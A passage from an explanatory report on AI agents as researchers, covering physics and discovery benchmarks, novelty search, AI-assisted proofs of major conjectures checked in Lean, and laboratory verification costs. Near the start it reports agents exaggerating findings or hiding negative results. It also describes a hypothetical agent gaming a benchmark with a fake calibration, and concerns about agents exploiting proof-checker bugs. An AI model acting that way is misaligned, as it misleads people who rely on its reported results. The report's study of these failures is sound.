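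Failing to act on a diagnosis undoes much of the benefit of self-correction in the six-stage example. If the agent still notices 80% of its errors but acts on only half of those, its chance of finishing the project correctly falls from 84% to 67%.

The 82.5% figure is less certain than it looks. This pattern requires a judgment about the agent's reasoning, and Fei and colleagues have less confidence in patterns of that kind. They also don't report how well the judge agreed with people on each pattern, and they checked the judge on the same 50 trajectories that the experts had used to refine the definitions. Human researchers also publish results they privately doubt, but nobody applied the 45 patterns to human research, so it is unclear how many of these failures would appear in an ordinary laboratory's files.

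The AI judge found that agents exaggerated their findings or concealed negative results in 78% of trajectories. In the few runs by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents did nearly the opposite, adding so many caveats that the papers became hard to read. Kirgis and colleagues had told the main agent to double-check its subagents' work and gave it several sources of criticism, which may explain the difference. The two tests also used different definitions, and Kirgis and colleagues had people read the logs instead of an AI judge.

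Fei and colleagues attribute the problem to the models rather than the harnesses because the same patterns appeared in all eight model-harness combinations. Their design can't establish this. Six of the combinations used Claude Code, and no model ran in more than one harness, so something the harnesses have in common could be the cause. They themselves suggest that a harness could reject a report until the agent has dealt with the flaws it found, but they didn't test this.

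### Whether newer models or better harnesses solve the problem

Newer models are clearly better at whole projects. *FrontierPhysics* (You et al., November 2026) gives an agent a brief like the one a supervisor might give at the start of a project, and ten hours to review the literature, choose a method, do the work and write a paper. The agent passes only if its numbers are right and the paper meets every condition the physicist considers essential. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model in the second shadow run, passed 7.1% of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra passed 23.2%, and Claude Opus 5.5 did best with 27.4%.

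Progress has been this fast partly because gains at each stage of a project compound. If a project had six independent, equally difficult stages, an agent that finished 7.1% of projects would succeed at each stage about 64% of the time, and one that finished 23.2% would succeed about 78% of the time. That moderate improvement at each stage would more than triple the share of projects finished. Under the same assumptions, finishing 90% of projects would take more than 98% reliability at each stage.

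A rate of 27% is impressive, given that the physicists reported spending an average of about 270 days on each original project. The scores may also be slightly too low, because experts found that grading errors had caused nine of GPT-6 Astra's 168 attempts in one configuration to be marked as failures. But most attempts still fail, including many that get the right numbers. Claude Opus 5.5 produced correct numbers in 45.8% of its attempts, but about four in ten of those failed one of the essential conditions.

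The remaining weaknesses also resemble the earlier ones. Experts judged that GPT-6 Astra had reasoned without enough rigor in 48% of its failed attempts and had shown poor physical intuition in 34%. For example, it kept adjusting one part of a method when the fault lay in another. Problems with the literature appeared in 27% of failed attempts, and problems with following instructions in 26%. Mistakes in the physics itself were less common. In one of InnovationEval's runs with newer models, Fable 5.1 likewise gave up on a technique that was known to work.

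Better harnesses help too. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks, with eight GPUs and 12 hours per run. The agents overestimated the novelty of their ideas, left computing power unused and quickly settled into small adjustments. The team then added instructions for generating ideas and managing experiments, and checklists for the agent to go through at set times. The average improvement over the published models rose from 10.4% to 20.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 4.4% to 8.1% for Codex with GPT-5.4.

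So some apparent limits of the model come from how people set it up. But every task in that experiment had a metric, so the agent could tell whether a change had worked. The agents in the shadow evaluations also had rules about exploration, regular reviews and a running count of their budgets, and they still stopped exploring early. After the pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the harness, but it made sweeping changes based on single examples and fixed none of the basic problems.

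An independent reviewer that can rerun the work may be more useful than instructions. In Fujimura's system, Claude Opus 5.5 reran each study and found problems of interpretation in all five first drafts, which GPT-6.1 Sol then fixed. This is a working version of the loop that Fei and colleagues say is missing, but it corrected finished studies and did not have to rescue a project whose whole approach had failed. No human expert graded the papers.

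Instruction drift may be the easiest of the five weaknesses to fix with software. With its *GPT-6 Astra* model, OpenAI introduced a new way for Codex to save and retrieve information when the model's working memory fills up. Earlier versions relied on summaries. If agents drift mainly because summaries lose their instructions, the new method should help on projects that last for days. It would help less when an agent remembers a rule but misunderstands it, which also happened in *FrontierPhysics*.

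The best test of the objection would be to repeat the shadow evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues plan to do so on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, but they do not appear to have published results as of early December 2026, and newer models already exist. Access is also a problem, because Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research and the team could not use it as a research agent in the first experiment. Rerunning some of the old models in improved harnesses could also show how much of any progress comes from the software around the model.

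## Unexpected findings and new explanations

An agent could complete every stage of a project and still miss its most important result, if that result answered a question nobody had asked. In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, radio astronomers at Bell Laboratories, found noise in their antenna that they couldn't explain. The noise was the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, which became important evidence for the Big Bang.

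### An antenna with too much noise

Penzias and Wilson wanted to measure faint radio waves from the halo around our galaxy, as Wilson explained in his Nobel lecture, *The Cosmic Microwave Background Radiation* (1978). They first tested the antenna at a wavelength where the halo should have been too weak to detect, so finding nothing would confirm that the equipment worked. Radio astronomers express the strength of such signals as a temperature in kelvins (K). Penzias and Wilson expected a total of 3.3 K, with 2.3 K from the atmosphere and 1 K from the ground and the antenna's walls, but they measured about 7.5 K.

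Penzias and Wilson called the excess noise their "antenna problem" and worked through the possible causes. They found no sign of man-made interference when they pointed the antenna at New York City. They measured the atmosphere's contribution by scanning from overhead almost to the horizon, and it was as small as they had assumed. Noise from the galaxy would have varied across the sky, but the excess did not. According to the Nobel Prize website's page *Robert Woodrow Wilson*, they spent a year on the search and even considered the pigeons nesting in the antenna. Then Penzias heard about an unpublished paper by physicists at Princeton University, who had calculated that the Big Bang should have left radiation of about this strength in every direction.

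If the antenna problem had been a benchmark task in 1964, the goal would have been to remove the excess noise, and the score would have depended on how close the reading came to 3.3 K. Penzias and Wilson would have failed, because the excess was still there after a year of work. An agent that subtracted 4.2 K from every reading and called it a calibration correction would have received full marks for removing the signal that turned out to be the discovery.

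Serendipity is finding something valuable while looking for something else. In this case it also required changing the question, from what was wrong with the antenna to what was filling the sky with microwaves. This is a bigger change than backtracking, which means trying a new approach to the same question.

Wilson describes two earlier receivers at Bell Laboratories that were also about 3 K noisier than their engineers had calculated, but the engineers paid little attention because the excess was smaller than their margin of error. Penzias and Wilson had built a switch that let them compare the antenna directly with a reference source cooled by liquid helium. This comparison showed that the excess came from the antenna or beyond it. They still needed the Princeton physicists' theory to understand the excess. An agent working in a sealed test environment might make the same measurement and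 never come across the explanation.

Most unexplained noise comes from faulty equipment, and a researcher who treated every odd reading as a possible discovery would finish very little. A fixed question protects against that, but a benchmark with a fixed question also gives no credit for pursuing an odd reading in the rare case where it matters more than the task.

### When pursuing an objective blocks progress

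Pursuing a fixed objective can also prevent an agent from reaching it. Lehman and Stanley (2011) demonstrated this in *Abandoning Objectives* with simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network controlled each robot, and an evolutionary algorithm improved the networks by repeatedly making altered copies of the highest-scoring ones. Ordinarily, a robot's score depended on how close it was to the goal when its time ran out.

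This score is misleading in a maze with dead ends that come close to the goal. Robots that enter a dead end score well and have many descendants, which crowd into the same place. To reach the goal, a robot has to take a route that at first leads away from it, but robots partway along that route score badly and die out. Lehman and Stanley call such a problem deceptive.

Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards robots for ending up somewhere new. The algorithm works as follows:

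- It records each robot's behavior, which in the maze is the position where the robot stops.
- It finds the k most similar behaviors among the current robots and an archive of earlier ones.
- It scores the robot by its average distance from them, ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where x is the robot's behavior and μᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbor.
- It adds the behavior to the archive if the score is above a threshold.
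- It makes altered copies of the robots with the highest novelty scores.

If k is 3 and the nearest behaviors are at distances of 2, 3 and 7, the robot's novelty is 4, the average of those distances. Once many robots have stopped in a dead end, stopping there adds almost no novelty, so the search spreads to the rest of the maze. The program checks whether each robot has reached the goal, but only to decide when to end the search.

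Lehman and Stanley compared the two methods with a third that selected robots at random. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that solved the maze.

| Robots selected for | Medium maze, 40 runs | Hard maze, 40 runs | Hard maze with two outer walls removed, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 3 | 2 |
| Novelty | 40 | 39 | 5 |
| Nothing (random) | 21 | 4 | not tested |

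In the hard maze, novelty search succeeded almost every time, while rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than random selection. In the medium maze, both methods always succeeded, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials.

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), by the same researchers, suggests that searching for a fixed objective may limit what machine learning as a whole can achieve. The maze supports the narrower claim that a score can rank a necessary intermediate step below a dead end. This can easily happen in research, where a new kind of method may do worse than a well-tuned old one until people have worked on it. An agent that keeps only changes that raise its score would drop the new method. The agents that crowded around an early leader in the trials Maier described may have had a similar problem.

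With the maze's outer walls removed, novelty search succeeded in only five of 100 runs, which was not significantly better than the ordinary method. Robots could wander off into empty space, where every stopping point was new but none helped them learn to get through the maze. This is a reason not to apply novelty search itself to science. Research has few comparable constraints, so an agent can easily produce an unusual analysis that is of no use to anyone. Some methods in *InnoGym* were novel but brought little gain.

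Novelty search also needs a measure of how different two behaviors are. In a maze, the distance between two stopping points is a good measure, but scientific ideas have no comparable one. The choice of measure was important even in the maze. When the algorithm compared robots only by their distance from the goal, it solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. The successful runs of the standard version took about 35,000 trials on average, which is practical in a simple simulation but not when each trial is an experiment lasting hours.

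It also matters that the original score was poor. A score based on the length of the remaining route would not have led robots into dead ends, but computing it requires knowing the way through the maze. Scientists with an ambitious goal often don't know the way to it either. Fixed objectives don't always hinder progress, though, as AI proofs of long-open problems show.

Penzias and Wilson had a precise objective and were not searching for novelty. Because they had calculated what the antenna should read, they could tell that 7.5 K was too high. Their case is an argument for letting researchers change their objective when the evidence calls for it, not for working without one.

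### Recovering a known finding

Benchmark designers can't easily wait to find out whether an agent's unexpected result is important, so many instead test recovery, which means reaching a finding that other people have already made. Recovery can involve much the same work as discovering something nobody knew, but the grader already has the answer.

FIRE-Bench withholds a paper's published conclusion from agents and grades them on how well they recover it. A language model splits the agent's conclusion and the paper's finding into separate claims and matches them. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the agent's claims that match the paper's) and recall (the share of the paper's claims that the agent recovered).

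A benchmark might split the U-shaped curve in *Lost in the Middle* into three claims, about the start, the middle and the end of the input. If an agent makes four claims and two of them match these, its precision is 2/4, its recall is 2/3 and its F1 score is 57%. If one of its other claims is a true and interesting result that the paper didn't report, the benchmark still counts it as an error, and the agent would have scored 67% by leaving it out.

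In August 2025 the best agent that Wang and colleagues tested averaged 46.7%. Newer models would probably do better, but some of the failures show how observing an effect differs from explaining it. In one source paper, researchers tested whether language models show racial bias in medical tasks. They removed every sign of race from patients' notes, then added only a racial label, so any change in the model's output had to come from the label. The agents added labels to notes that still contained other clues to the patient's background, so they could observe differences in output but couldn't tell what had caused them. None of the four agents averaged more than 34.2% on this task.

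Wang and colleagues also checked how often the answer key might have been unfair by sorting the agents' unmatched claims. Only 4.5% to 10.9% were plausible alternative findings, and nobody tested whether these were true. Most of the other claims contradicted the paper or had nothing to do with the question, so the answer key probably excluded few discoveries in 2025. However, the two agents with the highest overall scores also had the largest shares of plausible alternatives, so the problem could grow as agents improve.

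### Grading without an answer key

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthInsightBench*, argue that a fixed answer key makes it hard to credit a sound claim that the source study never made. They built 40 tasks from published studies in ten fields. An agent gets a dataset and a neutral research goal and decides what the data support. A language model grades how well the agent supports its claims, and a well-supported null result can score as high as a positive one.

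The judge checks each claim against 29 conditions in six categories, worth 100 points in total. The four harnesses in the first experiment ran on the same model and had similar average rates in each category.

| Category | Points available | Share of points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that others can trace and check | 45 | 78–81% |
| Robustness to changes in data or method | 15 | 9–14% |
| Controls and rival explanations | 15 | 11–16% |
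| Support from independent data | 10 | under 1% |
| Novelty | 10 | 83–87% |
| A concrete test that could refute the claim | 5 | 29–33% |

The agents documented their analyses well, but the analyses seldom ruled out other explanations. In one chemistry task, the data contain sharp spikes that look like a new physical effect but might come from how someone interpolated between measurements. An agent can check this by using a different interpolation method and seeing whether the spikes remain. Penzias and Wilson had the opposite problem, a real signal that looked like an equipment fault, and resolved it with the same kind of work. The agents scored 50.9 to 59.9 out of 100 on the chemistry task, mostly below their overall averages of 58.4 to 60.3.

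These results are weak evidence about the best current agents. Yang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a mid-range model, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. They ran each task once per harness and used a single AI judge that they had not yet compared with human experts. The score for independent data is partly an artifact, because some datasets couldn't be split into one part for finding a pattern and another for confirming it. The high novelty scores are also somewhat doubtful, because Gupta and Pruthi found that automatic checks often miss copied ideas.

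The benchmark still gives up to ten points per task for matching the source study's findings, though an agent can do well without those points. A larger limitation is that the other points depend mostly on how carefully the agent supports a claim, and barely on whether the claim matters. The report of unexplained antenna noise would earn many points for ruling out possible causes, but so would an equally careful report on a question of no interest.

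### Prediction and insight in EurekaBench

A model that predicts measurements accurately may explain very little. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) therefore scores prediction and explanation separately. It has 26 problems, prepared with ten scientists: ten in neuroscience, seven in astrophysics, three each in plasma physics and computer science, two in geophysics and one in chemistry. Each problem starts with an observation that existing understanding doesn't fully explain. In one, different models of how heat and particles move through a planned fusion reactor predict very different power outputs under the same operating conditions, and the agent has to find out why.

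The agent runs experiments, usually in a scientific simulator, and submits a proposed mechanism. This consists of a written explanation, a program that makes predictions from it and a log of the experiments. The submission receives three scores:

- **Scientific constraints.** Judges mark whether the mechanism respects each of the field's basic assumptions, with cᵢ = 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. It passes only if Σcᵢ equals the number of constraints.
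- **Predictive accuracy.** The program makes predictions for data the agent hasn't seen. Each criterion gets a score sᵢ from 0 to 1, and the accuracy is their average, Σsᵢ/n.
- **Scientific insight.** Judges answer yes-or-no questions about whether the mechanism explains or establishes something of scientific interest. Each answer yᵢ is 1 or 0, and the insight score is the average, Σyᵢ/m.

The benchmark has 306 insight questions, or about 12 per problem. A combined score adds the prediction and insight points and divides by the total available, (Σsᵢ + Σyᵢ)/(n + m). For example, a mechanism that earns 3 of 4 prediction points and answers 3 of 12 insight questions correctly has a combined score of 6/16, or 37.5%. If a mechanism violates any constraint, its combined score is zero.

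| | Predictive accuracy | Insight | Problems with a violated constraint | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human scientists' solutions | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 | 63.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 | 29.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9% | 25.9% | 17 of 26 | 19.4% |

The two best agents predicted almost as well as the scientists' solutions but supported far fewer insights. Scientists who read the agents' logs found that the agents often treated fitting the data as explaining it. In a problem about how a worm zigzags toward food, an agent adjusted the strength of connections between nerve cells until the simulated response matched the target, then presented the adjusted values as the mechanism.

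The agents also didn't pursue promising leads. On the fusion problem, Fable 5.1 recognized that one of its results might be a numerical artifact but didn't test this by changing the relevant setting. GPT-6 Astra noticed how the simulated plasma responded to changes in temperature and density but didn't investigate whether a different kind of turbulence might improve the reactor.

Sometimes an agent did pursue an anomaly well. While studying a model that predicts the brain's response to speech, Astra made two recordings that were identical for the first 25 seconds. The model's output for the two differed within the first ten seconds, so later sound was affecting earlier output. Astra noted that this did not show that a real brain anticipates what it will hear. The test was similar to the checks Penzias and Wilson ran on their antenna, except that here the instrument, the model, was the cause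 of the anomaly.

### How far to trust the insight gap

The comparison favors the human scientists because Geng and colleagues based the insight questions partly on existing findings about these problems, and the human solutions come from the same body of work. The other questions came from open problems in the source studies and from insights that the experts thought possible. Suppose half the questions came from existing findings and the human solutions answered all of those. Their overall score of 69.7% would then mean that they answered only 39.4% of the rest, slightly below Fable 5.1's average over all the questions. The agents might also do worse on the remaining questions, so this doesn't show that they are equal to the scientists, but the 27-point gap could greatly overstate the difference.

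For the same reason, the objection to fixed answer keys also applies to EurekaBench. An agent would get no insight points for explaining something the experts hadn't thought of. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that experts could assess such findings separately.

The agents also had only four hours, one GPU and at most 1,000 steps per problem, and Fable 5.1's runs cost about $24 on average. The human solutions are the current state of research on each problem. With more time, agents might explore more widely, though agents in the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues had six days and still stopped exploring early.

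AI judges graded the insights and probably erred in the agents' favor. Geng and colleagues report that scientists who reviewed some of the submissions found certain verdicts too generous. A fusion expert considered Fable 5.1's work on the reactor problem the best submission they had seen, but closer to the level of a master's student than a researcher.

The judges could also run the simulator themselves to see what followed from a mechanism, so Fable 5.1's 42.4% includes insights that it made possible but may not have had. In a second evaluation, the judges had no simulator and credited an insight only if the agent had stated it and run an experiment specifically to test it. Fable 5.1's score fell to 22.7%, but part of that drop comes from the stricter standard of evidence, so the difference isn't an exact measure of how much the judges contributed.

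Some of Astra's low scores may be due to unclear tasks. In a neuroscience problem about how worms navigate, Astra reported that the task didn't define the signals it was supposed to predict. It ran two simulations and concluded that "no navigation mechanism has been established". Fable 5.1 chose the relevant nerve cells itself and proposed a full mechanism, and the scientists criticized it for not justifying its choice of cells. If the signals were in fact undefined, Astra's answer was more honest, but that honesty could not raise its insight score.

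Agents may also have done poorly because they pursued the wrong goal. Geng and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 extra guidance on two problems. Telling it that a good mechanism should open up new research raised the insight part of its combined score by 10.0 and 7.9 percentage points. Giving it the insight questions raised that part by 32.5 and 15.8 points. The agent could evidently find more insights once it knew what to look for. But scientists who make a strange observation don't have a list of the questions it will answer, and working out those questions is a large part of the discovery.

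The best evidence that prediction and insight are different abilities comes from comparing agents, which doesn't depend on the human scores. Fable 5.1 and Astra had the same predictive accuracy, but their insight scores differed by 13 points. In astrophysics, the five Claude and GPT agents all scored between 67.1% and 69.8% on prediction, but their insight scores ranged from 33.6% to 63.4%. Across all the problems, when two agents differed on both measures, the better predictor had the lower insight score about 40% of the time. If the measures were unrelated, that would happen about half the time, so predictive accuracy is only a weak guide to how much an agent has explained.

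### Noticing the anomaly

EurekaBench starts after someone has noticed a strange observation and decided that it deserves an explanation. For the microwave background, this would be like giving an agent the excess noise in 1965 and asking what causes it. The engineers who had seen the excess earlier never reached the point of asking that question. FIRE-Bench also supplies the question. TruthInsightBench lets the agent choose its claims, but the agent can't build a better instrument or collect new measurements when something looks odd.

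Designers could test this skill by hiding a real effect in the data for an unrelated task. For example, an agent asked to improve a forecast might find that one group of sensors disagrees with all the others, for a reason more interesting than the forecast. Graders would check whether the agent investigated or at least reported the disagreement. Other versions of the task would need to contain ordinary faults, so that an agent couldn't do well by calling every oddity a discovery. These tasks would test whether agents take seriously a result that looks like a mistake, whereas the false results in *InquiTree* already test whether they question evidence that looks plausible.

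## Mathematics and laboratory science: the cost of checking a result

Agents fall short of good human work on most tests of research, but in 2026 they solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. These results are hard to explain if the benchmark failures show that agents can't do original work.

Open problems are in some ways a harder test than benchmarks, because nobody knew beforehand whether these could be solved. The successes also can't be due to contamination, because the proofs weren't in any training data.

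### Two results with new constructions

In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had posed in 2002. The conjecture is about problems such as Max Cut, where the goal is to divide a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Finding the best division is NP-hard, so computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can always do it. A method called semidefinite programming can guarantee about 87.8% of the best possible number of links. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is also NP-hard.

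*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for many years. Moshkovitz found that the proof introduces a new code (a redundant way of writing information) with a recursive structure unlike the codes researchers had been using. The proof passed Lean's check, but the paper was so badly written that Moshkovitz needed AI help to read it.

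The following month, OpenAI's model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is about polytopes, shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. The diameter of a polytope is the most edges you ever need to walk along to get from one corner to another. In the 1950s, Warren Hirsch asked whether the diameter is at most n − d for a polytope with n sides in d dimensions. A cube, for example, has six sides in three dimensions, and three edges are enough to join any two corners. In 2010, Francisco Santos found a polytope whose diameter is greater than n − d, so mathematicians turned to a weaker version of the conjecture, in which the diameter is at most some polynomial in n and d.

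Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls posing this version in 2010 to Polymath, a series of online collaborations among mathematicians. They could neither prove nor disprove it. According to Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, some researchers expected it to be true, others expected it to be false, and most wouldn't have bet either way. So the model had to work out whether it was true as well as find a proof.

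In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any operation on its quantum bits if it had access to a suitable source of ordinary yes-or-no answers. OpenAI's model proved that it could. According to Aaronson, most experts had expected the opposite. This is good evidence that agents can do more than fill in the details of an answer people already believe.

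People still had to work out what the results meant. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture matters because the simplex method, a standard way of solving optimization problems, traditionally moves from corner to corner along the edges of a polytope. If the shortest route can be extremely long, that version of the method can't always be fast. But Huiberts points out that practical programs don't stick to exact corners, and that the smallest counterexample seems to have about 10^(10^19) dimensions. Earlier work had shown that slightly changing a problem's limits makes the simplex method run in polynomial time, so the new result proves that such changes speed the method up, which Huiberts considers a more useful consequence.

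It is harder to tell how much people contributed to the disproof itself. Faisal notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the instructions, the computing time or the amount of human steering (*OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, 2026). More is known about people's role in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### How a mathematician and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

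Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859, in an eight-page paper on how many prime numbers there are below a given number. The answer depends on where the zeta function equals zero. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, all its zeros are complex numbers whose real part is between 0 and 1. Riemann thought it very likely that the real part is always exactly 1/2, but didn't pursue a proof.

The hypothesis limits how much the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. There are about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ primes below 10¹⁶. If all the relevant zeros have real part 1/2, the error in the estimate is roughly the square root of 10¹⁶, or 10⁸, ignoring some smaller factors. That is less than a millionth of the total.

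Anthropic's first result on the zeta function came from a failed attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. An employee, Jarred Sumner, had Claude work on the proof, and along the way Claude found something new about the zeros, which Anthropic calls an unintended byproduct. Claude offered to write up the finding and recommended that a number theorist check it. The resulting paper, from August 2026, names Claude as its author and credits Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the work. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Ralph Furman and Levent Alpöge, studied the result and took responsibility for communicating it. In this case an agent recognized a useful result that didn't answer its original question, but a benchmark that scored only whether Claude had proved the hypothesis would have given it a score of zero.

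OpenAI's October release included a proof that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. That result limits the error in the estimated number of primes below 10¹⁶ to roughly 10¹⁴, which is still a third of the total, but mathematicians had never before excluded zeros from a strip of any fixed width. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

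Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the Riemann hypothesis. He noticed that another argument in OpenAI's release resembled Sergei Stepanov's method for an easier version of the problem, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method relies on an expression that equals zero several times over at the same point. This repetition, called multiplicity, is hard to produce with whole numbers because it requires something like differentiating them.

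Alpöge knew of two ideas that worked together in a simple setting, and he steered the search toward a similar situation for the full problem. Claude did most of the difficult work near the end. It suggested imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, which turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain would have about √X links, so a sum up to a million would need about a thousand. Alpöge, who is not an expert in that part of the theory, was amazed by the suggestion. The whole effort took about six weeks.

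On November 20, Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a paper to explain it. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version exists but is about 60,000 pages long.

### How people checked 17 million lines in a day

No mathematician could read that much code, but nobody had to. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers established four things within about a day:

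- The formal statement says what Riemann meant. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
- The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people got the same output file.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent programs compared them.
- Every step follows from the rules. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the whole proof.

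*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the proof checkers' running times. The fastest checker, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took just under 28 minutes on 80. Older versions of con-leche couldn't process the proof because it used a feature they didn't support, but the current version accepted it.

The volunteers used several checkers because a checker can itself contain a bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a burst of such bugs in 2026, after AI models became very good at finding them. People worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner hasn't seen an agent try this without being told to. Breitner responded by writing con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. Such precautions make the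 check more trustworthy than almost any human review.

A manuscript from the same week shows how much slower the usual method can be. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a draft of more than 900 pages, without AI, that claimed to prove a more general version of the hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) says that readers using AI models reported problems within hours. It was still unclear whether the author could fix them, and four days later mathematicians were still working through the draft. The correctness of the AI proof was settled sooner, even though it had thousands of times as many lines of code as the draft had pages.

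### What was already settled, and what wasn't

Several stages of the project were finished before Claude started. Riemann had posed the question. Its importance was clear, since mathematicians had written hundreds of papers and books on what would follow if the hypothesis were true, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a $1 million prize. Mathlib's contributors had written down the exact condition for success, which requires every zero of the zeta function, other than −2, −4, −6 and so on, to have a real part of 1/2.

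Mathematicians had not settled on a route to a proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes Terence Tao as saying in March 2026 that mathematicians prized the problem partly because they expected it to require new mathematics or an unknown connection between fields. Tao had also speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A group of skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay Institute's prize problems by the end of 2026.

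The proof was more than mere optimization, even though people had supplied the question and the test of success, because finding a route to the proof was by far the hardest part of this problem. But research can be hard without including every part of the scientific process. Claude and Alpöge didn't have to persuade anyone that the question was worth asking, and they knew exactly what would count as an answer.

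In mathematics, checking results has become easier more quickly than interpreting them has. Williams says the proof is so long and rough that it's impossible to tell so far whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere. Alpöge expects it to become much simpler and plans to explain it. Lean can confirm that the hypothesis is true, but it can't identify which of the 17 million lines contain the important ideas.

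### How cheap checking makes failure affordable

Famous successes don't show how often agents fail. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives both attempts and successes for OpenAI's October release. The model worked on about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372 of them, or 9%. It fully solved about 234 problems, which is 63% of the 372 and about 6% of all the problems it tried. It solved special cases of another 27% of the 372.

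That would be an astonishing record for a mathematician, and it was cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failed attempts cost the same, the whole effort cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each fully solved problem. An agent that fails 94% of the time can be very productive if someone can easily identify the 6% of attempts that succeed.

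Lean does this best, but only 42% of the 372 results came with a complete Lean proof. People had to check the others by slower methods, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. An error in an unchecked result can also undermine other results that depend on it. One paper in the release claims to prove that no algorithm can decide whether an equation has a solution in fractions, and its proof relies on two other new results from the release. If each of the three independently had a 95% chance of being right, there would be only an 86% chance that all three were right.

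Even with a complete Lean proof, someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. This is easy when the statement is short and uses definitions that experts have already vetted. The statement of the October result on zeta zeros is nine lines long. In a newer field, where mathematicians don't yet agree on definitions, writing the statement might itself be a research problem.

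Announcing only selected successes could make agents look better than they are, but this is less of a concern for the Riemann hypothesis. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that AI might have solved other famous problems because they happened to suit it, whereas people had named this one in advance as a warning sign. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can test definitively, including making better AI. Williams thinks the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. Neither view settles how well agents will do when a test takes weeks or gives an unclear answer.

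### Well-defined physics

Theoretical physics has no equivalent of Lean in everyday use, but many of its calculations have a definite answer. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 50 such calculations from unpublished research, and the model got 49 right. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but the mistakes were in the human solutions. At this level, the answer key can be less reliable than the model, and it takes an expert's time to find the errors.

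The same model passed only 23% of its attempts at the whole projects in *FrontierPhysics*. Some of the gap must come from the size of the tasks, since a typical calculation in *TheoPhysEval* would take an expert only about a day. But the projects also left the choice of method to the agent. Someone who saw only the score of 49 out of 50 could easily overestimate how close the model was to doing a physicist's whole job.

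### When a check takes two weeks

To find out whether a compound affects cells, a laboratory researcher may have to order it, grow the cells, treat them, wait and measure the response. Suppose this takes two weeks, while a program can check a candidate solution to a mathematical problem in one second. Laboratories can test many candidates together, using standard plates with 96 small wells each. If one candidate in 1,000 works, the difference in speed is as follows.

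| | Program, one second per check | Laboratory, one candidate every two weeks | Laboratory, 96 candidates every two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates tested per week | 604,800 | 0.5 | 48 |
| Average time to test 1,000 candidates | 17 minutes | 38 years | 21 weeks |

Even when the plates are full, the program tests 12,600 times as many candidates per week. Robots could reduce the labor and fill more plates, but they can't make cells grow much faster. An agent that thinks ten times as fast would barely shorten the 21 weeks.

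Laboratory results are also noisy, whereas Lean makes practically no errors when it checks a proof. Suppose a test detects 80% of the compounds that work but also gives a positive result for 5% of those that don't. If only one of 1,000 compounds works, the test would produce about 50 false positives and have a one in five chance of missing the one that works. The researcher would have to test all 50 or so again, which would take another two weeks and still leave two or three false positives.

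A failed check is also less informative in the laboratory. When Lean rejects a proof, it identifies the step that doesn't follow, so the agent can repair that step. When a compound has no effect on cells, the hypothesis may be wrong, the dose may be too low, or the cells may have been in poor condition. Deciding which requires interpretation, the skill agents lacked when they gave up on good methods after faulty experiments.

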